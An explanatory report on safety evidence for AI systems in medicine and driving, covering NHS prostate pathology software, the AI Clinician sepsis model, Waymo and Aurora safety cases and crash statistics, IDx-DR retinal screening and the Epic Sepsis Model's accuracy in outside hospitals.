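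The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* describes the results more confidently. The study offers little evidence about late results or mismatched patients, because it included only cases that the software had processed successfully and did not systematically record technical failures. However, it excluded only 14 of 1,660 cases because of problems with the AI platform.

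### What is an all-clear worth?

Eight of the 11 pathologists answered a survey at the end of the study. They ranked the software as most useful for supporting a benign diagnosis when it flagged nothing. All eight were confident that, in most such cases, a pathologist would also find nothing worrying.

In the second-read phase, however, the software's negative predictive value was 76.7 per cent at one trust (23 of 30 all-clears) and 83.3 per cent at the other (20 of 24). Across the two trusts, about one all-clear in five was wrong by the study's definition.

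Nine of the 11 wrong all-clears were borderline diagnoses called atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), a term pathologists use for a small area that looks suspicious but does not prove cancer. Browning and colleagues counted ASAP as a positive diagnosis, although Paige had not trained the detector to recognise it as a separate category. If only definite cancers count as misses, the number of correct all-clears rises to 30 out of 30 at the first trust and 22 out of 24 at the second.

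The nine cases could still lead to harm, because ASAP signals a higher risk of prostate cancer and a patient whose doctors overlook it may miss closer monitoring. Pathologists also disagree about where ASAP begins, so a different pathologist might have called some of the nine benign. The safety case should state which claim the hospital is making, since "no definite cancer" is much easier to support than "nothing that needs follow-up".

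The high proportion of patients with cancer or ASAP also lowered the negative predictive values. At the first trust, 211 of the 250 patients had one of these diagnoses. The software flagged 96.7 per cent of them but missed seven, so seven of its 30 all-clears were wrong. If one patient in five had cancer or ASAP, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a negative predictive value of about 99 per cent.

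In the last phase, the negative predictive value ranged from 86.7 to 100 per cent across the three trusts, and all six cases that the software wrongly cleared were ASAP. These figures may overstate the software's accuracy, because the study judged it against the pathologist's final diagnosis, and in that phase the pathologist could see the software's answer from the start. If an all-clear led a pathologist to call a doubtful area benign, the study would have counted the all-clear as correct. The share of ASAP diagnoses at the first trust fell from 9.2 per cent in the second-read phase to 3.9 per cent in the last. Browning and colleagues suggest that this could be chance, or that pathologists were unusually cautious when they knew the software would check their work.

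### The AI Clinician: safety rules without a correct answer

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors keep the patient's blood pressure up with fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that tighten blood vessels, but they disagree about how much to give and when. Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician to learn better doses from the records of intensive care patients. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward. The model received a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty if they had died.

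*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses parts of AMLAS to examine the safety of one such system and describes a difficulty in defining safe treatment. A safety engineer needs rules that separate safe from unsafe treatment, but if doctors could write rules that fully defined safe treatment, they could follow those rules and would not need the AI.

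In University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), two of the researchers explain how they set safety rules for an AI that recommends doses when nobody knows the ideal dose for a given patient. Doctors do know that some extremes are dangerous, so in the researchers' approach the rules set the limits of acceptable treatment and the AI looks for the best dose within them. They compare this to stopping a self-driving car from reversing into a wall, which removes one obvious danger but does not make the car safe in every situation.

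The team defined four hazards, giving too little or too much of each treatment, and turned each into a scenario that a computer could find in the records. Blood pressure here is the average over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, roughly indicates whether a patient has too little or too much fluid.

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often doctors made it |
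|---|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure left untreated, which can cause organ failure and death | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 times (54%) |
| Blood pressure driven too high, which can cause bleeding and stroke | Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose, above 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
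| Lack of fluid left untreated | Blood pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Fluid overload, which can cause organ failure | Blood pressure of at least 75, more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid and central venous pressure of at least 15 | Maximum fluid, above 240 ml an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

In three of the scenarios, the original AI Clinician recommended fewer unsafe decisions than doctors made. The difference in the third row of the table was not statistically significant.

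The researchers then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for every decision that matched one of the scenarios. Leaving aside the way the method discounts later rewards, the total for a patient became:

reward = survival reward − 30 × number of unsafe decisions

They found by trial and error that 30 was the amount needed to change the model's behaviour. Doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions across 984,269 decision points. The original model recommended 20,079 unsafe decisions and the retrained one 18,929, which is 12 per cent fewer than the doctors made but only 6 per cent fewer than the original model recommended.

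The retrained model still recommended thousands of decisions that the team had described as obviously dangerous, because a penalty discourages a decision without forbidding it. A few lines of conventional code could block all of them, but the scenarios have exceptions. Some patients with brain injuries need high blood pressure, for example, and doctors have no agreed threshold for blood pressure that is too low. The software could instead require the doctor to confirm any such recommendation, which would allow exceptions while guarding against accidental ones.

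Exceptions also weaken the comparison with doctors. In more than half of the cases of very low blood pressure, the records show that doctors gave almost no treatment. Some of these patients were probably dying and receiving only comfort care, although the team had tried to exclude them. Others were relatively well, and their doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low pressure. The records do not include the doctors' reasons, so the count does not distinguish deliberate decisions from mistakes. The results also come from the model's training data, not from separate verification data.

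The researchers also estimated an overall score for each approach in points of reward, not survival rates. Doctors scored about 0, the original model 99.5 and the retrained model 90. The retrained model scored lower than the original partly because of the new penalties, so the drop does not show that more patients would die. The models' high scores also do not show that the AI would save lives, because they are estimates from records of patients whom doctors treated. Festor and colleagues describe the system as a proof of concept that was not ready for use on patients.

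The four scenarios also omit a hazard that depends on two consecutive doses. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) applied the five guidewords to a similar sepsis model. Under "incorrect", they considered the wrong drug, the wrong dose and a sudden change of dose. Vasopressors act within minutes, so a sharp drop in dose can make blood pressure collapse and a sharp rise can cause a stroke, even if a doctor might reasonably choose either dose by itself.

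The original model recommended at least one dose jump of more than 0.75 micrograms per kg per minute for 35 per cent of 2,160 test patients, while doctors had made such a jump for 3 per cent. The team gave the model information about the change from the previous dose and added a penalty for large jumps, which cut the model's figure to 8 per cent. The team concluded that the new model met the safety requirement that sudden changes should be "close to clinician practice", although its rate was still nearly three times the doctors'.

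## How can a company show that its driverless cars are safe enough?

Before a company puts driverless cars on public roads, it has to use engineering analysis, simulation and supervised driving to predict how safe they will be. Afterwards, it can check the prediction by counting crashes. Most of the published evidence comes from Waymo, whose driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Waymo hasn't yet driven far enough to show that its cars reduce deaths.

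### A safety case for a whole service

The safety case for SMIRK's pedestrian detector assumed that somebody else had dealt with the rest of the car. A whole-vehicle safety case can't assume that. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, describe how Waymo builds one for its entire ride-hailing service, including dispatchers, roadside crews and the remote staff who advise a car in a confusing situation. They sort hazards into three groups:

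- Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot between sensors.
- Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist.
- Operational hazards come from running the service, such as a malicious person getting into a car.

A control from one group can address a hazard from another. For example, if a parked van could hide a child, Waymo could move a sensor or make the car slow down wherever something blocks its view.

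For behavioural hazards, Favarò and colleagues check the evidence along five dimensions: how severe the harm could be, whether the car starts the conflict or responds to someone else's mistake, which skill the test measures, whether every part of the system is working, and whether the evidence concerns single events or averages. This helps expose gaps. For example, a company might have thousands of tests in which other drivers make mistakes but none in which a camera on its own car has just failed.

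Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, organises its safety argument by the qualities it wants the system to have. The qualities in its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) include driving proficiently, failing safely, improving continuously and operating with resilience. Future Transport News' *The lifecycle of a Safety Case at Aurora* puts the number of claims at about 550 for trucks that customers own and run with nobody behind the wheel. Aurora assigns each claim to a team, which has to find evidence for it. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework development and tailoring* calls for evidence about the company's processes as well as its product, such as internal audits confirming that staff follow procedures.

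Aurora says it has completed safety cases for several releases, but its public framework lists claims without the evidence for them. Waymo's paper describes methods without results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either company has proved what it set out to prove.

### What counts as safe enough

Waymo's safety case aims to show an absence of unreasonable risk. Under ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the circumstances. This definition can cover every kind of harm, but it doesn't set a numerical limit on risk.

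Positive risk balance, the requirement that driverless cars do less harm overall than human drivers, is easier to measure. A German ethics commission proposed it in 2017. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, consider it necessary but not sufficient. They cite one argument for deploying cars that are only 10 per cent safer than human drivers. They also cite a study that found people might tolerate cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe.

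A favourable comparison may also have little to do with the automation. Suppose a new car has automatic emergency brakes, which most older cars lack. Its software could drive worse than a person would in the same car, but the car could still be safer than average because of its brakes. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

A 2020 ethics report for the European Commission set the stricter criterion that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. Koopman and Widen quote an example in which driverless cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. These cars would fail the criterion, but banning them would mean 900 more deaths overall. Whether a fleet passes also depends on how finely one divides road users. A fleet might be safer for pedestrians in general but more dangerous for road workers, and a group that small may have too few crashes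 to measure the added risk.

### How many miles would prove it?

Suppose a fleet has F fatal failures per mile on average, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−Fn) when F is small. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below F, a company must drive so far that a fleet with rate F would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

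e^(−Fn) = 1 − C

n = −ln(1 − C) / F

For 95 per cent confidence, the company must drive about three times the average distance between failures at the benchmark rate, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the company must drive about 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 mph. Injuries are much more common, so the same calculation for injuries gives only 3.9 million miles.

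A clean record is the best case. If people die, the company has to drive further to support the same claim.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 10 | 1.6 billion |

Showing a modest improvement over human drivers takes even more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a true death rate 20 per cent below the human rate would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference. Measuring a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles.

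*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The error is obvious for a large improvement such as 80 per cent fewer deaths, where Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 177 million miles, less than the 275 million needed with no deaths. An exact calculation gives about 580 million. A company therefore needs far fewer miles to demonstrate a large improvement than a small one, but it still needs hundreds of millions.

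The formula assumes that the driver never changes, so strictly, the count of miles should restart with every software update. If cars running a new release drive 10 million miles without a death, that record alone shows only that the release's death rate is below about 30 per 100 million miles, or 27 times the human benchmark.

Few engineers would ignore everything that happened before an update, so a company may count each earlier mile as a fraction w of a new one. After m earlier miles without a death, the company would need:

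new miles = 275 million − w × m

With 200 million earlier miles at half weight, the company would need another 175 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) is about how insurers should weight earlier evidence when a car's operating conditions change. The hard part is justifying w, the weight given to earlier miles. A company that sets w at 1 is assuming that the update changed nothing important, which is what the company needs to prove.

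### Simulators and test tracks

Since no company can drive that far before launch, much of the early evidence has to come from simulators and closed courses. On a closed course, engineers can repeatedly send a dummy pedestrian in front of a real car, using its real sensors and brakes. But they can stage only a limited number of situations, and existing test protocols were designed for systems that assist a human driver. *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, by Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, examines the difficulties of using these protocols for driverless cars. For example, a standard test may require a car to approach a dummy at a fixed speed, but a driverless car chooses its own speed and may slow down before the emergency begins.

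Simulation can cover far more situations. Waymo puts its software into conflicts that other road users start, and compares it with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger, which is a harder standard than the average driver. It also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the one who had to respond. These results are evidence that the software avoids some deadly human mistakes, but they can't reveal mistakes that no human driver would make, because all of the crashes came from human driving.

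*TeraSim* (2025) uses simulated traffic to look for dangers that engineers have not listed. In about 6,000 runs, a simulated car controlled by the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, had 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, more than 2,000 times the human rate that the paper uses. The software received the correct position of every object from the simulator, so perception errors did not cause any of the crashes. The high rate could be due to a poor planner, unusually dangerous simulated traffic, or both. A simulated crash rate is weak evidence about safety until engineers have validated the simulator.

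Companies check a simulator's accuracy by simulating events whose real outcome they know. They can repeat a track test in the simulator and compare stopping distances, or run the car's software on real and simulated images of the same street and compare what it detects. They can also check whether simulated drivers leave the same gaps and have as many near misses as real ones. These checks are weakest for serious crashes, because there are few real ones to compare with.

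The most direct check is to predict a crash rate before launch and compare it with the actual rate afterwards. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb et al., 2020) describes monitoring that shows whether the cars perform as well as the company assumed when it approved their release. A single match proves little, though, because if a simulator predicts ten injury crashes and the fleet then has ten, the true average for that distance could still be anywhere from about 5 to 18.

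### Deciding to launch

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo uses when it reviews a release.

| Criterion | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily attackers could get in and how much harm they could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests for each requirement |
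| Collision avoidance | Responses to conflicts that others start, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles by severity, compared with human rates |
| Impeded progress | Cars that stop, slow down or get stranded where they shouldn't |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
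| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve the remaining risks on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service and action when problems appear |

The list draws on all three ideas of "safe enough". Its overall goal is an absence of unreasonable risk, but it also includes a comparison with human crash rates and a separate review of the safety of vulnerable road users.

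The person responsible for each method writes a report, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can approve a limited launch to reduce the harm that a wrong prediction can do. For example, it can cap the fleet's mileage, exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, or introduce the software gradually.

No formula combines the twelve results into one score. Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet add up such different risks, although a single event has been enough to block a release. They also leave out Waymo's numerical targets, saying that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. That may justify not proposing a universal limit, but it doesn't explain why Waymo can't publish its own. Without the targets, outsiders can't tell how bad a result must be for the board to refuse a launch.

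### What the crash records show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
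| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The published figures imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and three serious crashes where they would have had 58. The intervals in the table follow from these counts if the human benchmark is treated as exact. Waymo's method also allows for uncertainty in the benchmark, but this makes little difference because humans drive so many more miles. The interval for serious crashes is wide because there were only three.

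The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where it has driven few miles. It also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive:

benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in area × human crash rate in area)

Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and drive the same distance in each. Their average is four, but if Waymo does 80 per cent of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 5.2. Waymo does not adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data don't include it.

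*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the latest peer-reviewed study from Waymo's researchers, covers a smaller total of 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. It found statistically significant reductions in all three outcomes. The reduction in injury crashes was 79 per cent, according to Claims Journal (2026).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit research group, has since done its own analysis of 736 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. It picked out the crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo also had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

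The overall rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there was little data (Carrier Management, 2026). The result is based on 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, so it is consistent with a reduction of anywhere from 59 to 75 per cent. Kusano and colleagues had already analysed Waymo's driving in the same period, so the IIHS study is an independent check of their analysis but covers the same miles.

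### Is there enough evidence about deaths?

Waymo says that it hasn't yet driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it reports deaths together with serious injuries.

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to the point where the result would depend on the choice of benchmark. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, it would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed, even with no deaths. Koopman and Widen cite a later American rate of one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, 222 million miles without a death would be enough, but a single death would raise the requirement to 351 million. Neither rate is a fair benchmark for Waymo, because both include freeways and country roads.

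The large reduction in serious crashes makes a reduction in deaths likely. Waymo also points out that speeding, alcohol and distraction are leading causes of fatal crashes among human drivers, and that its cars avoid all three. But the ratio of deaths to serious injuries could differ for driverless cars. Koopman and Widen warn against using less severe crashes to predict deaths, because one faulty update could cause a cluster of fatal crashes before the company withdrew it.

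### How far can the comparison be trusted?

Some critics, including Streetsblog USA (2026), think the average human driver is too low a bar. The average includes drunk and distracted people, and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. The UN rules instead compare driverless systems with a "competent and careful" driver. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average driver shows how they affect safety on today's roads. It adds that nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so there is no reliable crash rate for them. Even if careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 64 per cent lower than theirs.

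Insurance records partly address the objection that driverless cars are being compared with older cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when Waymo was compared with recent cars that had modern driver assistance, so newer equipment explains little of the difference.

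Human crash records are also incomplete. Waymo must report even minor contact, while many people never tell the police about a crash. Waymo's injury benchmark therefore assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported, based on a national estimate that may not fit each city. Without this correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so it may understate those reductions. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting might also explain the weaker IIHS result in San Francisco.

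Another criticism is that Waymo supplies much of the data about itself. It files the crash reports and publishes the mileage, and IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available. In Waymo's defence, federal regulators can investigate missing reports, and anyone can download its data and repeat the calculations. But these checks won't be enough if fleets keep growing. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS paper, calls its method of coding crash descriptions unsustainable and recommends better national data.

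*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types for every company that files federal reports. This can show where driverless cars have unusual problems but not whether they crash more often. For example, rear-end crashes make up 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes but only 17 per cent of those in the human benchmark. Waymo's rate of rear-end crashes is still 48 per cent lower than the benchmark, and their share is high because its rate of other crashes is lower by an even larger margin.

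An average can also hide harm to a particular group. Waymo's breakdown by road user shows 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists and 82 per cent fewer involving motorcyclists. These figures suggest that the cars meet the European report's criterion for broad categories of road user, but they don't show whether the cars meet it for smaller groups, such as road workers or children getting off a school bus.

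New kinds of failure are harder to rule out because every car in the fleet runs much the same software. Koopman and Widen point out that a power cut or an overloaded phone network could affect hundreds of cars at once, which violates the mileage formula's assumption that failures are independent. A bad update could do the same, and might barely change Waymo's overall crash rate. If one release had twice the human rate of injury crashes for 10 million miles, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would fall only from 82 to 75 per cent, although that release would have been involved in about 75 injury crashes, compared with about seven at Waymo's usual rate.

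## Does a diagnostic tool's accuracy hold up in new patients?

Diagnostic software is usually less accurate on new patients than in its developers' own tests. The drop can be only a percentage point or two, or large enough to make the tool barely worth using. Regulators can count driverless-car crashes, but nobody keeps a similar count of missed diagnoses, and a doctor who finds a tumour late may never learn that software cleared an earlier scan. Hospitals therefore depend on studies, some of which are much more informative than others.

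### Five kinds of study

| Study | What researchers do | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Run the software on stored cases from the hospitals that supplied its training data | Whether it learned anything that applies beyond the training examples | Whether it works anywhere else |
| External validation | Run it on patients from other places or periods | Whether its accuracy carries over | Whether doctors would act on its output |
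| Reader study | Ask doctors to judge the same cases with and without it | Whether it improves their answers | How they behave in a busy clinic with real patients |
| Prospective study | Enrol patients first, then collect the software's results as care proceeds | How it copes with everyday staff, equipment and missing data | Whether patients do better than they would have without it |
| Randomised trial | Assign patients by chance to care with or without it | Whether it changes what happens to patients | Whether the result holds in another health system or for a later version |

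The categories can overlap, since an external validation can also be prospective. Articulate Pro, the NHS study of prostate biopsies, was prospective but not randomised.

A retrospective test can overstate a diagnostic tool's accuracy. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes a model that screens photographs of the retina for 15 diseases. Its developers divided their data by photograph, so pictures of the same patient could be in both the training set and the test set. The model could then score well by recognising eyes from the training set. When they kept each patient's photographs together, the average F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, fell from 0.93 to 0.62.

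External validation reveals other problems, including lower performance on outside patients. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found this in all six studies it reviewed. One model's accuracy fell only from 92.3 to 91.1 per cent. Another model kept its sensitivity in older trauma patients, but its specificity fell from 94 to 70 per cent, so the share of healthy patients who got false alarms rose from 6 to 30 per cent.

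### IDx-DR: a diagnosis without a specialist

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. No specialist checks its results, so its accuracy matters more than the accuracy of a tool that only assists a doctor.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the prospective study that led to the system's authorisation in the United States. Ten primary-care sites enrolled 900 people who had diabetes but no known retinopathy. After four hours of training, staff at each site took the retinal photographs for the software. For the reference diagnosis, certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic photographs and a second type of retinal scan, and a specialist reading centre graded these images.

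The researchers could compare the two results for 819 people. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form, and cleared 556 of the other 621. Its sensitivity was 87.2 per cent and its specificity 90.7 per cent after statistical adjustment, which was needed partly because the trial had recruited extra high-risk patients. The sensitivity was above the trial's target of 85 per cent, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true figure could be below the target.

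An almost identical version had reached 97 per cent sensitivity in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to poorer photographs, less selective recruitment and a stricter reference standard. Experts in the laboratory test had judged the same pictures as the software, whereas those in the trial saw more than twice as much of the retina and could detect swelling that a flat photograph does not show. Some of the disease that the software missed in the trial would therefore not have been recorded as a miss in the laboratory.

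The main results also exclude 73 people. Forty had no complete reference diagnosis, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent. The other 33 got no answer because their photographs were too poor, and ten of them had the disease. A clinic has to send patients who get no answer to a specialist, or it will miss the ones who have the disease.

#### What a positive result means

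Nearly a quarter of the people in the trial had the disease, and 73 per cent of the software's flags were correct. Fewer would be correct where the disease is rarer. With sensitivity rounded to 87 per cent and specificity to 91 per cent, the positive predictive value is 52 per cent when 10 per cent of patients are ill. When 1 per cent are ill, it is:

(0.87 × 0.01) / (0.87 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) = 9%

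At 1 per cent, specialists would examine about 11 people for each real case. Abràmoff and colleagues point out that this wouldn't lead to unnecessary treatment, because a specialist sees everyone the software flags. The extra referrals could still fill appointments that other patients need.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity stays the same, but sensitivity also depends on the patients. The software caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, so it must have done worse on milder cases. A clinic that sees mostly early disease should expect lower sensitivity than in the trial.

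#### A harder test in Germany

Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the software on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff did not use eye drops to widen the pupils and could not retake photographs that the software rejected. In the American trial, nearly a quarter of participants needed drops and about a third needed more than one attempt.

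The software gave a result for only 63 per cent of the German patients. The average age was 46 among patients with a result and over 60 among those without one. Staff could not get a full set of pictures for 37 per cent of patients with severe disease in the left eye, compared with about 10 per cent of patients overall. A screening programme that counted only completed tests would overlook many of the people who most needed testing.

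When the software did give a result, it detected 94 per cent of severe cases. It rated the disease as more serious than the examining ophthalmologist did in 41 per cent of patients and as less serious in 5 per cent. Hunfeld and colleagues consider overestimates the safer kind of error, and even specialists often disagree about mild and moderate disease. The study is also a poor test of the authorised use, because it included children and people who already had retinopathy, while FDA authorised the software only for adults aged 22 or over with no previous diagnosis of the disease.

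The quality of the photographs also depended on practice. A medical student's share of unusable results fell from 47 per cent on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19 per cent after a break of more than six months. A safety case for this software therefore needs evidence about staff training as well as the algorithm.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic's electronic record system, which more than half of American hospitals use, includes a model that repeatedly estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Researchers often judge such models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 50 per cent.

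Epic reported an AUC of 76 to 83 per cent for its sepsis prediction model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a 2021 external validation that found an AUC of 63 per cent. The researchers analysed 38,455 hospital stays, and the patient developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model missed 67 per cent of those cases, yet it raised an alert for 18 per cent of all patients, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. About 95 per cent of the patients it didn't flag were free of sepsis, but so were 93 per cent of all patients.

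Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap to the company's definition of sepsis and did not accuse it of miscalculating. The definition relied on billing codes and dated the illness from the moment a clinician intervened. A model built that way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, and training does not reward it for spotting a case they missed.

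A later study tested how much the model relied on doctors having already acted. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) reports results for 77,000 hospital patients:

| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions during the stay | 87% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Only those before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 53% |

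Doctors order a blood culture, which checks for infection in the bloodstream, when they already suspect a problem. The model did little better than chance before doctors ordered the culture, when a warning would have been most useful.

#### The successor

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own patients' data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. To compare the sites fairly, they set the alert threshold at each one to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

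| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Alert threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than the original, which scored between 65 and 84 per cent at the same four sites. Epic's own figures for the new version, 83 to 86 per cent, fall within the range that Wong and colleagues found. The new version's AUC fell by only one to three points when they ignored predictions made after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, all of which doctors order when they suspect sepsis.

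A hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. The last row of the table concerns patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. The researchers excluded them because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that period. If those patients count as missed, sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60 to about 42 per cent.

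False alarms remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

### Why accuracy drops

A diagnostic tool can lose accuracy in a new hospital partly because hospitals use different equipment, treat different patients and record the same facts in different ways. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. An early-warning model may also learn one hospital's habits. *Toward universal representations of the living* gives the example of a model that relies on how often staff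 order tests and monitor patients. If nurses in its first hospital check worrying patients more often, frequent checks are a useful clue there, but not in a hospital where nurses check everyone every hour. Accuracy can also drift within one hospital as its patients and practices change.

#### Labels that stand in for the disease

Developers rarely have a perfect record of who was ill, so they use substitutes such as billing codes or one doctor's opinion. Some risk models use the cost of a patient's care as a substitute for how much care the patient needs. People with poor access to healthcare cost less, so such a model can rate them as healthier than they are.

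The choice of label can change a result even if the software and patients stay the same. In a Dutch study that *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes, IDx-DR had 91 per cent sensitivity under one set of grading criteria and 68 per cent under another. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found a similar effect for the second version of Epic's sepsis model. They ran it silently on 198,494 hospital visits, so its scores could not influence doctors. Its AUC was 94, 89 or 85 per cent under three official definitions of sepsis. A developer could truthfully report only the highest figure, but a hospital that used another definition would get a lower one.

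#### Shortcuts

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on something that merely accompanies the illness. The original sepsis model seems to have used doctors' suspicions this way. In chest X-rays, a shortcut might be a marker that a particular hospital puts on its images, or a tube that doctors insert after making the diagnosis.

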